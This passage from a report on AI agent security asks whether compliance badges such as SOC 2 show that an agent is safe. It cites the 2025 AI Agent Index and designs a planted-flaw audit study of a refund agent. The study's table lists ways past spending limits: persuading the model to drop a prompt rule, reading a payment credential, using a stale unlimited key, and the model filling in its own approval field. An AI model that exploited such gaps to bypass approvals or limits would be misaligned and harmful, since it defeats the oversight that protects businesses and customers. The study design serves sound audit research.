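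Researchers could learn more by following the same companies before and after certification, or by studying companies that got certified only because a large customer began to require it. The best evidence would come from an experiment that offered free certification to randomly chosen small businesses and compared their losses with those of the rest. The experiment would need many businesses because serious breaches are uncommon.

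Even if certification greatly reduced claims, that would not show that an agent is secure. The reduction could come from companies installing updates and using stronger passwords, which would not affect an agent's refund limit.

### What is public about 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how little an outsider can learn about agents from their developers' compliance claims. It covers public information up to the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, web browsers that act for the user and tools for building business agents.

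| What they looked for | Result among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Any compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 | None documented for 5 |
| A safety report specific to the agent, not just its model | Published for 4 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | None disclosed for 25 |
| Testing by an outside party | Documented for 3, no information for 23 |

General compliance claims were much easier to find than evidence about how the agents behave. The researchers noticed that business platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for instance, lists SOC 2 among the credentials for its agent builder, Breeze. It also says an outside firm ran a penetration test, but doesn't give the method or the results. By default, agents built with Breeze ask for approval before they act, but customers can set up agents that run without it. A buyer needs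 to know how the approval step works, and can't learn this from a SOC 2 badge.

Developers may have run tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries in the index. Some developers may share test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, as companies commonly do with SOC 2 reports. The index also predates the AICPA's joint offering based on AIUC-1, so agent-specific certificates may be more common now. Still, the index suggests that at the end of 2025, agents with a general compliance badge usually had no public test results.

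### How far the older evidence applies to agents

The findings about standards probably apply even more strongly to agents. Twelve of the issues that Stevens and colleagues found in the tax rules concerned phones, laptops and cloud storage, which had been in use for years when the researchers read the 2016 edition. Standards writers have had less time to catch up with agents. The payment card working group did accept at least one correction quickly once somebody reported it, but the tax agency sent only automated replies to nine attempts at contact over three months.

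The scanning study is a good guide to what tests can miss when they examine an agent only from the outside. No scan could detect six of the shop's 35 flaws, because they concerned how the shop stored card details and passwords. A tester who can only chat with a refund agent would have much the same trouble detecting the spare payment key.

The study is weaker evidence about auditors who visit a company, interview its engineers and inspect its systems, because Rahaman and colleagues didn't test any such audits. An experienced SOC 2 auditor might well ask whether a safeguard is in the right place, which a scanner can't check, so it would be unfair to assume that auditors miss misplaced safeguards as often as the scanners missed flaws.

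Agents are also harder to test than the shop because a limit in a system prompt can work one day and fail the next. The shop's flaws stayed the same until the researchers changed them.

### A planted-flaw study of agent audits

None of these studies measured how often auditors overlook a misplaced safeguard in an agent. Researchers could measure this by adapting the method of Rahaman and colleagues. They would set up a small company that runs a refund agent, build several versions of the agent, and submit each version to real audits. Each version's list of controls would include the same $100 limit.

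| Version | Where the limit takes effect | The planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment service, for every key the agent can reach | None |
| 2 | The system prompt | A customer can talk the model out of it |
| 3 | The refund tool | The agent can use a command line and read the payment credential |
| 4 | The payment service, for the agent's own key | A file the agent can read contains an old key with no limit |
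| 5 | The refund tool, unless an approval is on record | The model fills in the approval field itself |

The sound version matters as much as the flawed ones. Without it, an auditor who rejected every agent would get a perfect score.

The researchers would record whether the auditor found the flaw, whether the report mentioned it, and whether the company had to fix it to pass. They would then make only the required fixes and try to get $400 out of the agent. This would distinguish auditors who miss a way to get the money from those who notice and accept it, as the original study did for scanners.

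If the company lied in its written assertion, the study would mostly measure how well auditors detect lies, so the company would have to describe each control accurately, for instance by saying that the limit is in the prompt. Its staff would answer every question truthfully but would not volunteer the flaw. In the version with the old key, the people who speak to the auditor should not know that the key exists, since such keys usually survive unnoticed.

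Audit firms would also need to consent, because they sign a professional opinion. They could agree in advance to receive a test client within the next two years, without knowing which client is the test. The scanning companies in the original study did not know about the experiment, and the researchers withheld the companies' names partly because some companies' terms banned publishing test results. Firms that agree to a test are probably more careful than average, so the results would likely make the profession look better than it is.

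A type 1 examination would be a sensible place to start because it doesn't require months of real transactions and would test the main claim of SOC 2's defenders, that a competent auditor will reject a badly placed limit. Later rounds could cover type 2 reports, ISO/IEC 42001 and certificates based on adversarial tests.

Cost is the main obstacle to such a study. Rahaman and colleagues spent only $1,198 on scans, but DeepDelver's employer first received a quote of $15,000 for SOC 2. At that price, 100 audits, or 20 of each version, would cost $1.5 million. Even 20 audits per version would give imprecise estimates. If 15 of 20 auditors passed the agent with the limit in its prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 53% to 89%. That would be enough to show that most auditors in the study's population miss the flaw, but not to rank individual firms.

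A cheaper study could pay auditors to spend a few days examining a file of documents and a test copy of the system. They would know that someone was watching, so they would probably try harder than usual. If many of them missed the flaw even then, the full study would be well worth its price.

Either study would let buyers work out how much a clean report should reassure them. Suppose half of all refund agents have a sound limit, and auditors pass 95% of those. If they also pass 80% of the agents with a misplaced limit, a clean report raises the chance that the limit is sound from 50% to only 54%:

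(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

If auditors pass only 20% of the flawed agents, a passing report raises the chance that an agent is secure to 83%. A retailer could reasonably rely on this second report for small refunds, but the first is hardly more useful than no report.
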